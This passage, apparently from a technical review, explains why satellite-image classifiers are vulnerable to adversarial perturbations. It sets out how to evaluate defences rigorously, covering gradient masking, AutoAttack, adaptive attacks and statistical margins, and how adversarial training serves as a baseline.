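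### How small changes add up

The oldest explanation for these failures is simple arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly, and that a linear model with many inputs is easy to upset. Take a model that computes one score from all pixel values:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the pixel values x lie between 0 and 1, the weights w are fixed and b is a constant. An attacker who wants to lower the score lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every one that has a negative weight by ε. No change then works against another, and the score falls by

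ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · n · (mean absolute weight)

A EuroSAT patch has 12,288 inputs. With ε = 2/255 and a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the worst-case change in their weighted sum is 2/255 × 12,288 × 0.01, or about 0.96.

Suppose a positive score means "forest", a negative one means "pasture", and the model converts the score into a probability with the logistic function. A patch with a score of 0.5 has a 62% probability of being forest. The attack lowers its score to −0.46 and the probability to 39%, so the label changes to pasture. For a patch with a score of 3, the same attack lowers the probability from 95% to 88%, so the label stays the same. With ε = 8/255, the attack lowers the score by about 3.9, which is enough to change the second patch's label to pasture too.

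Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because the effects of its individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and each pixel value moves up or down by 2/255 at random, the score typically moves by only 0.009. The deliberate change moves the score about 111 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixel values, 12,288. Szegedy and colleagues observed the same pattern with handwritten digits.

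An AID image has about 88 times as many inputs. With the same mean weight, the worst-case change would be almost 85, and no classifier could withstand even the smallest perturbation. In practice, the weights tend to shrink as the number of inputs grows. For example, if each pixel is replaced with four identical copies, the model can give the scene the same score by using four times as many weights, each a quarter of the size. The worst-case change is then still 0.96. Common training methods encourage this because they penalise large weights, which favours spreading an effect over many pixels.

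The larger image may also contain new detail. If every additional pixel carried independent information, the weights would only need to shrink with the square root of the number of inputs to keep the scores in the same range. The worst-case change would then grow by the square root of 88, to about 9. Real images lie somewhere between these cases, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other without being identical. Many models also shrink the image before they process it. (Fu and colleagues used 224 × 224 pixels for all their datasets.)

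The measurements on overhead images only partly fit the linear account. Chen and colleagues argued that attacks on such images were unavoidable because of the large number of inputs, but they did not test this by varying that number. Repeating the attack step would gain the attacker nothing against a perfectly linear model, and their ResNet-50 on UCM does look nearly linear, since single-step FGSM fooled it on 1,449 images and multi-step BIM on 1,450. The AID results of Mei and colleagues suggest the opposite, because AutoAttack caused errors on almost every image while single-step attacks left many answers intact.

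### Useful but fragile features

The linear account explains why a small change can have a large effect on a score, but not why a change computed on one network should fool another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that images contain patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. People do not notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps it predict the label.

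In the central experiment, researchers slightly changed photographs until a network mislabelled them, for example labelling a dog as a cat. They put the changed images into a new training set with these labels, which all looked wrong to a person. A fresh network trained on this set labelled unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance. Learning to associate a dog's shape with "cat" would have produced wrong answers, so the network must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also held for real cats.

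This would explain why attacks transfer between networks, because two networks trained on similar images will pick up many of the same fragile patterns. Xu and Ghamisi's early-layer attack succeeds on overhead images, which fits that idea and shows that different networks share weaknesses at the level of edges, colours and fine patterns. It does not show that those patterns are useful for classification. Testing that would require repeating the relabelling experiment on EuroSAT or AID.

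### Small datasets, texture and background

Chen and colleagues attributed some of the failures to the scarcity of labelled overhead images, because their ResNet-50 failed far more often on UCM than on the two larger datasets. They suggested that a richer dataset gives a network more features to rely on, and that the boundaries between classes are closer together when there are few classes.

Two results count against dataset size as the explanation. Chen and colleagues' InceptionV1 withstood almost every attack after training on the same UCM images. And in Xu and Ghamisi's tests, all 16 networks kept more of their accuracy on UCM than on AID, although the AID networks had almost five times as many training images and more classes. The AID images also differ in resolution and content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size any better than Chen and colleagues' does. A fair test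 would train one network on increasingly large shares of a single dataset and attack every version with the same budget.

Reliance on texture is a more plausible cause, though most of the evidence comes from photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) showed networks a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and the networks tended to classify it as an elephant. Overhead images often offer little besides texture to distinguish classes. At 10 m per pixel, a pasture and a field of annual crops may differ only in colour and a faint grain. A change of 8/255 can imitate or erase that grain but cannot create the shape of a runway. If reliance on texture contributes to the failures, the farming classes in EuroSAT should fail at smaller budgets than highways and rivers, which have a shape. Reporting results for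 each class would test this.

The CBA patterns of Mei and colleagues hide an aircraft in overhead scenes by changing the ground around it, so the detectors must be relying on that background. The area covered seems to matter a great deal. The Swin detector scored 0.975 against an older type of patch that lies beside the aircraft, but 0.029 against the full background, with both patterns computed on YOLOv5n. These results don't show how much of the damage comes from the computed pattern and how much from replacing plain tarmac with something colourful. Testing a printed background of random colours would separate the two.

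In radar target recognition, the problem begins with MSTAR, a commonly used test collection of radar images of military vehicles in which the ground around a vehicle is correlated with its type. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground each contributed to the networks' decisions, and found that the networks had overfitted to the ground. Unlike sensitivity to tiny changes, this weakness can cause errors without an attacker, since a network may misidentify the same tank on different soil. It also gives an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle a reason to alter the ground around it.

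## Testing a defence so that the result can be believed

A test can prove that a model fails, but not that it withstands every attack. If PGD changes an image's label, it has found an adversarial example. If it doesn't, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or PGD failed to find one. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack, and a weak attack sets that limit too high.

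Random testing is likely to miss the rare failures that an attacker deliberately looks for. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion.

### Gradient masking

Most white-box attacks use the model's gradient to find adversarial examples. A defence can stop these attacks by making the gradient useless, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

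The gradient can vanish by accident, through rounding. Suppose a model has two classes and gives a patch a score of 3 for forest and 1 for pasture. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 88% for forest, and the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the remaining 12%. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 doesn't change which class scores higher for any image, so the model gives the same answers and has the same adversarial examples. But the remaining probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

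Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found zero gradients caused by the limits of computer arithmetic in a published defence for small photographs. The defended model classified 81.30% of clean images correctly, and 79.67% after a PGD-type attack on the usual loss. A wider set of attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes the same problem in networks trained on images of ballots.

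Other defences mask the gradient by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three causes of masking and a way to get around each.

| What spoils the gradient | Example of a defence | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| A step without a usable slope | JPEG compression before classification | Runs the step as usual, but computes the gradient through a smooth stand-in (BPDA) |
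| Fresh randomness in every run | Random resizing and padding | Averages the gradient over many runs (EOT) |
| A very long chain of computation | Repeated clean-up by a generative model | Searches only among images that the clean-up would leave unchanged, or uses a stand-in |

One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually flips none of the digits, so an attack has no slope to follow. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255, against a white-box attack they had written for it. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had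 made the model less robust.

The developers' own results contained a sign that their test was flawed. Adversarial examples computed on a different model had already lowered the accuracy to 67%, which was further than the attack using the defended model's weights had lowered it, although an attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

### How the rules were learned

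Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that Athalye and colleagues examined. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two, adversarial training and a close relative of it, withstood the attacks.

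Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist in 2019, in a paper that breaks no further defences. They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item on it.

Croce and Hein then tested 49 models from recent papers with one fixed set of attacks. For 48 of them, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

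By 2020, most developers of defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to get past thirteen published defences, almost all of which had been tested this way. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. In many cases, the developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

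None of these studies used overhead images, so their numbers do not carry over to EuroSAT or AID. The reasons for the failures still apply, because they concern gradients and loss functions rather than image content.

### The test, in order

Before running any attack, the tester states the budget ε, the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows, which is assumed to include how the defence works. It helps to plan several budgets, say 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, and to keep increasing them until accuracy reaches zero. The resulting curve of accuracy against budget is one of the best ways to spot a broken attack.

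**PGD needs enough steps and restarts.** Carlini and colleagues report that attacks on photographs at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million. If doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy further, the first run was too short. They also recommend trying different step sizes and at least ten random starting points. By this standard, the ten-step PGD test that Mei and colleagues ran on AID is preliminary.

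The attack software may be faulty. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares attacks under the same limit on queries to the model, found implementation errors that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. A tester can guard against this by first attacking an undefended copy of the model. The copy's accuracy should collapse, as it did for all of Mei and colleagues' classifiers.

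**Add AutoAttack.** Croce and Hein combined these four attacks in it:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, applied to the usual loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that cannot vanish through rescaling;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and looks only at the model's scores.

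The special loss divides the lead of the correct class by a gap between other high scores. Multiplying every score by 100 scales both numbers equally, so the ratio stays the same and the rounding problem above disappears. The version in AutoAttack uses the four highest scores, so it cannot run unchanged on a model with only two classes, such as forest and non-forest. It also targets at most nine wrong classes per image, which covers all of them on EuroSAT but only nine of 29 on AID.

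**The evaluation should include a longer gradient-free attack and a transfer attack.** AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000 queries per image, but Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks can need over 100,000. For the transfer attack, they suggest computing adversarial examples on the same network without the defence and on an adversarially trained network. Neither computation uses the defended model's gradients, so gradient masking cannot interfere with it.

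A test should include an attack designed for the specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues first read the defence's paper and code and ask why existing attacks might fail. They then look for a loss that rises only when the attack is getting closer to success, and attack the whole system, including any step that cleans the image. They make the attack more complex only when the simple version fails.

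How much work this takes depends on the defence. If training used rotated images but the finished model classifies each image in the ordinary way, PGD can attack it directly. If the model rotates each image at random before answering, the attacker has to average over rotations. A detector that rejects suspicious images gives the attacker a second target, because the altered image must get the wrong label and also look normal to the detector. One method is to pick a genuine image of another class and change the attacked image until the network's internal values for the two match. (The dispute over AmI, an explanation-based detector discussed later, is about an attack aimed at the detector.)

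Accuracy under attack is best reported image by image, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. In Croce and Hein's study, one defence with a reported accuracy of 52.4% had accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% under the four attacks in AutoAttack. It classified only 18.50% of images correctly under all four, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images. Averaging the four figures would have given 43%.

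### Why AutoAttack is not enough

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and recent work shows why it should remain a minimum. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that pairs every class with a dummy class. During training, the model learns to classify attacked images of cats, for example, as "dummy cat". In use, it converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

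An ordinary attack tries to push the image out of "cat", and the easiest way to do that is to push it into the dummy class for "cat", which does no harm. On small photographs at 8/255, the defence kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 29.52% when Yu and colleagues used a loss that lowers the scores of the class and its dummy together. The gradients had worked in both tests, but AutoAttack's objective was wrong for this defence.

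Defences that clean the image with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise in many small random steps, are also hard to test reliably. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes one, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of such defences, and one in which PGD averaged over the randomness was a stronger attack. It still evaluates its defence with AutoAttack, computing gradients through the full system, so that readers can compare the result with adversarial training. That is a reasonable aim, but the comparison favours the defence whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates more.

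An adaptive test can also count in a defence's favour. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One, Hyperprior, did well when the attacker computed gradients through it, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that replaced it with a smooth stand-in to compute gradients, which is typical of gradient masking. Two models that reconstruct images more realistically lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks, which is much better evidence of robustness than a high score under PGD alone.

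Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs its own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving AI agents the papers and code of published defences to attack. The best agent succeeded on 21% of 51 real implementations. Another agent succeeded on 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but on only 13% of the real ones. The agents used models from early 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what an agent could do in late 2026. If agents have become good at this, researchers will have less excuse for publishing a defence without testing it against an adaptive attack.

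### Signs that an attack has failed

An attacker with more options can always ignore the extra ones, so a stronger attack should never do less harm than a weaker one. If it does, the search for harmful inputs has gone wrong.

| Result in the paper | What the stronger attacker could have done instead |
|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) does more harm than many (PGD) | Submitted the FGSM image, which is within the same budget |
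| Accuracy at 16/255 is no lower than at 8/255 | Kept the changes that worked at 8/255 |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | Ignored the weights and run the black-box attack |
| Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy | Left the images alone |

The first three are among the signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The usual cause is that PGD has got stuck or that the gradient points the wrong way. A flat curve is harmless once accuracy has reached zero, but a curve that levels off at 40% suggests that the attack is missing adversarial examples that the larger budget allows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a clearer case, a network on which a larger budget did not always make the attack more effective.

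The last row follows from the same reasoning, since the unaltered image is always within the budget. Here the cause may be more ordinary than masking. The two figures may come from different test images, a column may be mislabelled, or the attack may move the image in the wrong direction. Some anomalies in the EuroSAT and AID results discussed later need these checks.

No defence can work at a budget of ε = 128/255, because the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square, which contains nothing to recognise. If a model still scores 60% accuracy at this budget, the attack software has failed to find images that fool it.

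The absence of warning signs is only weak evidence that a test of a defence worked, though the presence of one is good evidence that the test failed. Many papers treat their absence as proof that the defence does not mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against this. It studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs of Athalye and colleagues do not cover every case of masking. A test can also fail when there is no masking, as when the dummy-class defence misled AutoAttack without hiding any gradients.

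### Sampling error and the constant answer

Strong attacks are slow, so testers often run them on a few hundred images. Suppose a model classifies 28% of 200 attacked images correctly. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 200) = 0.062

or about 6 percentage points, so the accuracy on all such images probably lies between 22% and 34%. A rival defence with 33% on another 200 images is not clearly better. With 5,000 images, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

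Testing both models on the same images makes it easier to tell whether one is better, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose the first model gets 56 of the 200 images right and the second gets 66. If the second model gets ten images right that the first gets wrong, and the reverse never happens, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the second gets 22 right that the first gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 12, chance could easily produce the same gap.

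This margin accounts only for the choice of images. A weak attack inflates the figure however many images the tester uses. Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next, so a careful comparison trains each model several times.

A second check is whether the model's predictions still depend on the image. If a model always predicts the same class, no attack of any strength can change its prediction, and it is correct on every image of that class. The largest EuroSAT class has 3,000 of the 27,000 images, and the largest AID class has 420 of 10,000. If the test set has the same proportions, a model that always predicts the largest class scores 11.1% on EuroSAT and 4.2% on AID, with or without an attack.

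A defence's accuracy under attack is evidence of robustness only if it is clearly higher than these figures. An accuracy of 14% on 200 EuroSAT images is not high enough, because the margin of error is nearly 5 points and the true accuracy could be below 11%. The constant model also keeps 100% of its clean accuracy under attack, so it would rank first in papers that report only the drop in accuracy. Clean accuracy therefore belongs beside every robustness figure. A count of the model's predictions by class will also show whether it has drifted towards a single label.

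### What overhead images add

Tests on satellite images need three further decisions, which the general checklists do not discuss.

The result of a test depends partly on where the test images come from. Neighbouring tiles from one scene share soil, season, haze and sun angle. If a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, the model is tested on near-copies of its training images. Both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack may then be higher than in a region absent from the training data. A land-cover mapper who plans to use the model in a new country should hold out whole regions for testing.

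Tiles from the same scene also tend to fail together, so the margin of error above is too small for them. Suppose the 200 images are 20 tiles from each of ten scenes, and the correlation between the results for two tiles in a scene is 0.2. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as it would be for independent tiles. The 200 tiles carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the margin grows from 6 points to almost 14.

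A paper has to state which spectral bands the attacker may change, because a EuroSAT patch has 53,248 values with all 13 bands but only 12,288 with three. Sentinel-2 does not record data on a scale from 0 to 255, so a fraction of 255 is a poor unit for the attack budget, ε. Suppose a lake's values in a short-wave infrared band fill only the lowest 2% of the scale. A change of 8/255, or about 3%, is then larger than all the variation the band records across the lake. The tester should set ε for each band in its original units, before the software rescales the values for the model.

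Finally, the user may care about a whole scene rather than a single tile. Suppose errors on different tiles are independent. If the model classifies each attacked tile correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote over nine tiles is right about 90% of the time. If the model is right on each tile 90% of the time, but the attacker needs only one wrong tile among 50, the attack succeeds in more than 99% of scenes. Errors on real tiles are not independent, so neither figure can be used as a forecast, and the tester has to attack whole scenes and count how often the user's final answer is wrong.

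## Adversarial training, the defence to compare against

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images, recomputing the attacks as the network learns. When Athalye and colleagues attacked nine published defences, only adversarial training and a closely related method withstood the attacks. A new defence is therefore worth having only if it outperforms adversarial training or strengthens it when the two are combined.

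### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image, with every value between −ε and ε, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum describes the attacker, who picks the worst change for the current weights. The outer minimum describes the trainer, who picks the weights. One training step goes as follows:

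1. The software draws a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. It moves each image to a random point within the budget.
3. It keeps the weights fixed and runs PGD to raise the loss. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255.
4. It keeps the attacked images fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on them, still using the correct labels.
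5. It discards the attacked images and draws the next batch.

The software can't reuse the attacked images, because an image that fools the old weights may not fool the new ones.

Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, even though they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

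The linear forest-and-pasture model described earlier shows how adversarial training changes the weights. An attack with ε = 2/255 lowered the score of one forest patch from 0.5 to −0.46. Ordinary training computes the loss from the score of 0.5, which gives 0.47, while adversarial training computes it from −0.46, which gives 0.95. For any image, the attack moves the score toward the wrong class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A weight therefore helps only if the pattern it responds to differs between forest and pasture by more than the attacker can erase. Adversarial training shrinks the other weights, including some that were useful on clean images, which is one reason clean accuracy tends to fall.

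### Budget, steps and starting weights

A larger training budget protects against larger changes, but it also makes the task harder. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an 18-layer network trained with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 kept 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A model that always gives the same answer scores 10% on this dataset, so the network was close to useless at 32/255. A small budget can leave a model vulnerable to larger changes. A digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 of the full range lost accuracy sharply soon after the attack exceeded that value.

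The computing time for adversarial training depends mostly on the number of attack steps. Ordinary training runs each batch forwards and backwards through the network once. Seven-step PGD adds seven such passes, so a run that took one day takes about eight. FGSM adds only one, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images at large perturbation budgets learned to recognise those images and had no robustness to PGD. Adding random noise before the single step helps at some budgets but not others. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 22.68% for this single-step method at 8/255 and 23.78% for ten-step PGD. At 32/255, the single-step method scored 0.00% and ten-step PGD 4.13%.

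A trainer can avoid much of this work by starting from a network that someone else has already trained adversarially and adapting it to overhead images. Another option is to train a new network to reproduce the internal features of two teacher networks, one accurate on clean images and one robust. Researchers have used both methods to make overhead-image models resist patches with less computation during training. Adaptation can reduce robustness, so the tester has to attack the finished model rather than rely on the original's robustness.

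Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to predict one class for every image, although the same networks classified well when trained on clean images.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 99.44% for an undefended reference model on CIFAR-10, compared with 82–94% for models trained to resist changes of 8/255. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design, but a substantial gap remained when the comparison used undefended models of the same design.

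### Reference results on CIFAR-10

The best-known result for adversarial training comes from Mądry and colleagues, whose network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The table gives the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attacks at 8/255.

| Attack | Where the attacker computed it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | An undefended copy of the network | 86.0% |
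| PGD, 7 steps | Another adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

The transfer attack from an undefended copy did almost no damage. Xu and Ghamisi also used an undefended model, a ResNet-18, to compute their published, fixed set of attacked overhead images, so a defence could score well on that set and still fail against an attacker who has its weights.

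RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and records a lower figure if another attack reduces accuracy further. As of April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that replaced one of its operations with a smooth approximation lowered this to 73.10%.

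The leading model is a very large network, adversarially trained on a dataset that included 300 million synthetic images. EuroSAT has only 27,000 images, so using the same method would require a good generator of satellite images. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who trained the model, predict in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that robustness would level off at about 90% with further scaling. They estimate that human performance would level off there too, because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

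### Results on overhead images

*Assessing the Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Du and Zhang, 2021) is the early reference study for scene classification. Xu, Du and Zhang attacked well-known networks on three datasets of high-resolution images and reported that adversarial training made the networks significantly more resistant. However, *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey with the same first author, notes that the evaluation used only FGSM. This limits the evidence, because the CIFAR-10 experiments showed that a network can learn to resist FGSM and still have no defence against PGD.

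The most informative figures come from hyperspectral images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared plain adversarial training with RSAT, a version that other researchers designed for remote sensing. RSAT first trains the network on clean images, then minimises the sum of the losses on clean and attacked images. All figures are accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18.

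| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | Plain | 97.09 | 75.33 | 90.53 | 72.85 |
| Pavia | RSAT | 86.82 | 28.83 | 39.98 | 25.22 |
| Houston | Plain | 92.50 | 34.20 | 83.85 | 27.52 |
| Houston | RSAT | 95.84 | 6.16 | 14.63 | 3.58 |
| Washington | Plain | 88.14 | 77.92 | 80.32 | 77.77 |
| Washington | RSAT | 94.25 | 40.04 | 54.87 | 36.91 |

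Plain adversarial training was far more robust on all three, although RSAT had higher clean accuracy on two. The choice of attack matters as much here as on CIFAR-10. The plain Houston model's accuracy was 83.85% under C&W, three times its accuracy under AutoAttack.

Most of the loss came from RSAT's clean pretraining. Adding that stage alone cut accuracy under AutoAttack by more than half on each of the three datasets. It also reduced clean accuracy on Houston to 41.33%, which suggests something went wrong in that training run. I would not conclude from this table that clean pretraining always harms robustness.

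Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found that plain adversarial training on hyperspectral data can concentrate errors in one class. In a scene of Pavia University, many misclassified samples were labelled "meadows", while on EuroSAT the errors were spread more evenly. They then added adversarial training to six networks that other groups had designed to be robust. Accuracy under 50-step PGD rose in all 24 combinations of network and dataset, so adversarial training is worth using even with a specialised architecture. On Pavia, SSFCN rose from 13.52% to 23.38%, and the strongest network, S³ANet, from 78.65% to 86.37%.

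Object detection needs a more complicated inner attack because a detector has to classify an object, place a box around it and state its confidence. A change that disrupts one of these tasks may not disrupt the others. In *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025) attack all three during training and adjust the loss to balance robustness across object categories. On DIOR, a collection of overhead images for object detection, they report substantially better detection under PGD and high accuracy on clean images. In *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2024) say that earlier methods tend to lose accuracy as they gain robustness.

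Adversarial training also needs a label for every image, and datasets of overhead images are small, which makes overfitting more likely. Xu, Bai and colleagues describe using self-supervised learning to add unlabelled images as one response.

### Purification and robust representations

Purification cleans an image before the classifier sees it, so the classifier doesn't need retraining. Early work on overhead images used a denoising network for this. *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) instead uses a diffusion model that filters out the fine patterns typical of attacks while trying to keep the structure of the scene. Some of the attack may remain after cleaning, so the method also compares the network's early features with those of normal images. It then switches off feature channels at random, and is more likely to switch off those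 that attacks disturb most.

The abstract reports consistent gains on UCM and AID against several types of attack, but does not mention AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. Testing with an adaptive attack is particularly important for this defence because its long chain of diffusion steps and its random switching-off can both mask gradients.

Purification also moves the defence's computation from training to use. A full Sentinel-2 scene of about 110 km by 110 km contains over 29,000 EuroSAT-sized patches, and the diffusion model has to clean each one.

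Robust representation learning changes the features the classifier uses. *Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the features whether an image is clean or attacked. The main network learns to prevent this by producing similar features for both kinds of image. That alone could produce features that contain nothing useful, so a further training term rewards mutual information, a measure of how much the features reveal about the image.

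Li and colleagues tested the method with FGSM and with one-iteration PGD, which is nearly the same as FGSM. Of these studies on overhead data, only the hyperspectral one by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues clearly reports results under AutoAttack. Plain adversarial training is simpler to test than the rival defences because it adds no cleaning step or randomness to the trained model, so PGD and AutoAttack can use the model's gradients directly.

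### Patches and fog

Adversarial training lowers the loss only for the changes that the inner maximum includes, so training against small changes may give little protection against patches. Two linear models illustrate this. Each has 12,288 weights whose absolute values add up to 123, so an attack of 8/255 on the whole image lowers either model's score by at most 3.9. In the first model, all the weights are equally large. In the second, half of the total weight lies inside a clearing of 10 by 10 pixels. If an attacker can change only the 300 values in that clearing, but by up to half of the full range, the first model's score falls by at most 1.5, while the second's can fall by 31. Training against small changes penalises only the total weight, so it does not distinguish between the two models.

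Small changes can also take different forms. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, tested ten models from RobustBench using several measures of the size of a change, and found failures that a test with a single measure misses.

Fog is a less clear case. FogFool changes pixels by far more than 8/255, but most of the damage comes from a small adjustment on top of plain fog, so adversarial training might offer partial protection. Zhuang and colleagues did not test this, but they did try two simple ways of cleaning the image, JPEG compression and a smoothing method. On a DenseNet-121, smoothing reduced the success rate to 22.8% for AutoAttack and 23.8% for PGD, but FogFool still succeeded in 68.3% of cases. None of the attacks was adapted to the smoothing, so the two low figures don't show that it would stop an attacker who knew about it.

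The objective works with any set of allowed changes, so a trainer who expects patches or fog can include them in the inner maximum. For the land-cover mapper, the training attack would make large changes to a small cleared area and leave the other pixels unchanged. Sun and colleagues likewise treat clouds as a separate threat and propose a separate defence. The trained model still has to be tested against other kinds of attack, because training against clouds does not ensure robustness to printed patches.

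### What a badly tuned baseline does to a comparison

Li and colleagues report that their method beats adversarial training by 8.2 percentage points under attack, 83.6% to 75.4%, on RSSCN7, a dataset of 2,800 Google Earth images in seven classes. But the undefended network scored 74.3% under the same attacks, so adversarial training gained only 1.1 points, and it lowered accuracy on clean images to 79.8%. Adversarial training helped more on SIRI-WHU, where it raised accuracy under attack from 63.1% to 77.5%, while the new method reached 85.4%.

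An undefended network that keeps 74.3% accuracy has not been tested against a strong attack. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Mei and colleagues' undefended classifiers to almost zero on AID. The datasets and networks differ, but the gap is so large that it is unclear how Li and colleagues' method compares with good adversarial training.

Several ordinary mistakes can weaken a baseline:

| Mistake | How it shows | Remedy |
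|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks in training, at a large budget | High accuracy under FGSM, almost none under PGD | Train with more steps |
| Attacked images computed once and reused | The old images no longer fool the network, but new ones do | Recompute them for every batch |
| A network that is too small | One class dominates the predictions | Use a larger network or a smaller budget |
| Training for too long | Accuracy under attack peaked earlier in the run | Keep the best version, chosen on separate validation images |

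The last mistake is easy to make because more training usually helps on clean images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks just after the first reduction in the learning rate and then falls significantly. Stopping a new defence at its best point but running adversarial training to the end therefore gives the new defence an unfair advantage.

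A fair comparison gives the adversarial training baseline the same network, training images, starting weights and tuning effort as the method being tested. It also includes ordinary data augmentation in the baseline, since Mądry and colleagues already used random crops and flips to train their CIFAR-10 network.

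## What data augmentation adds

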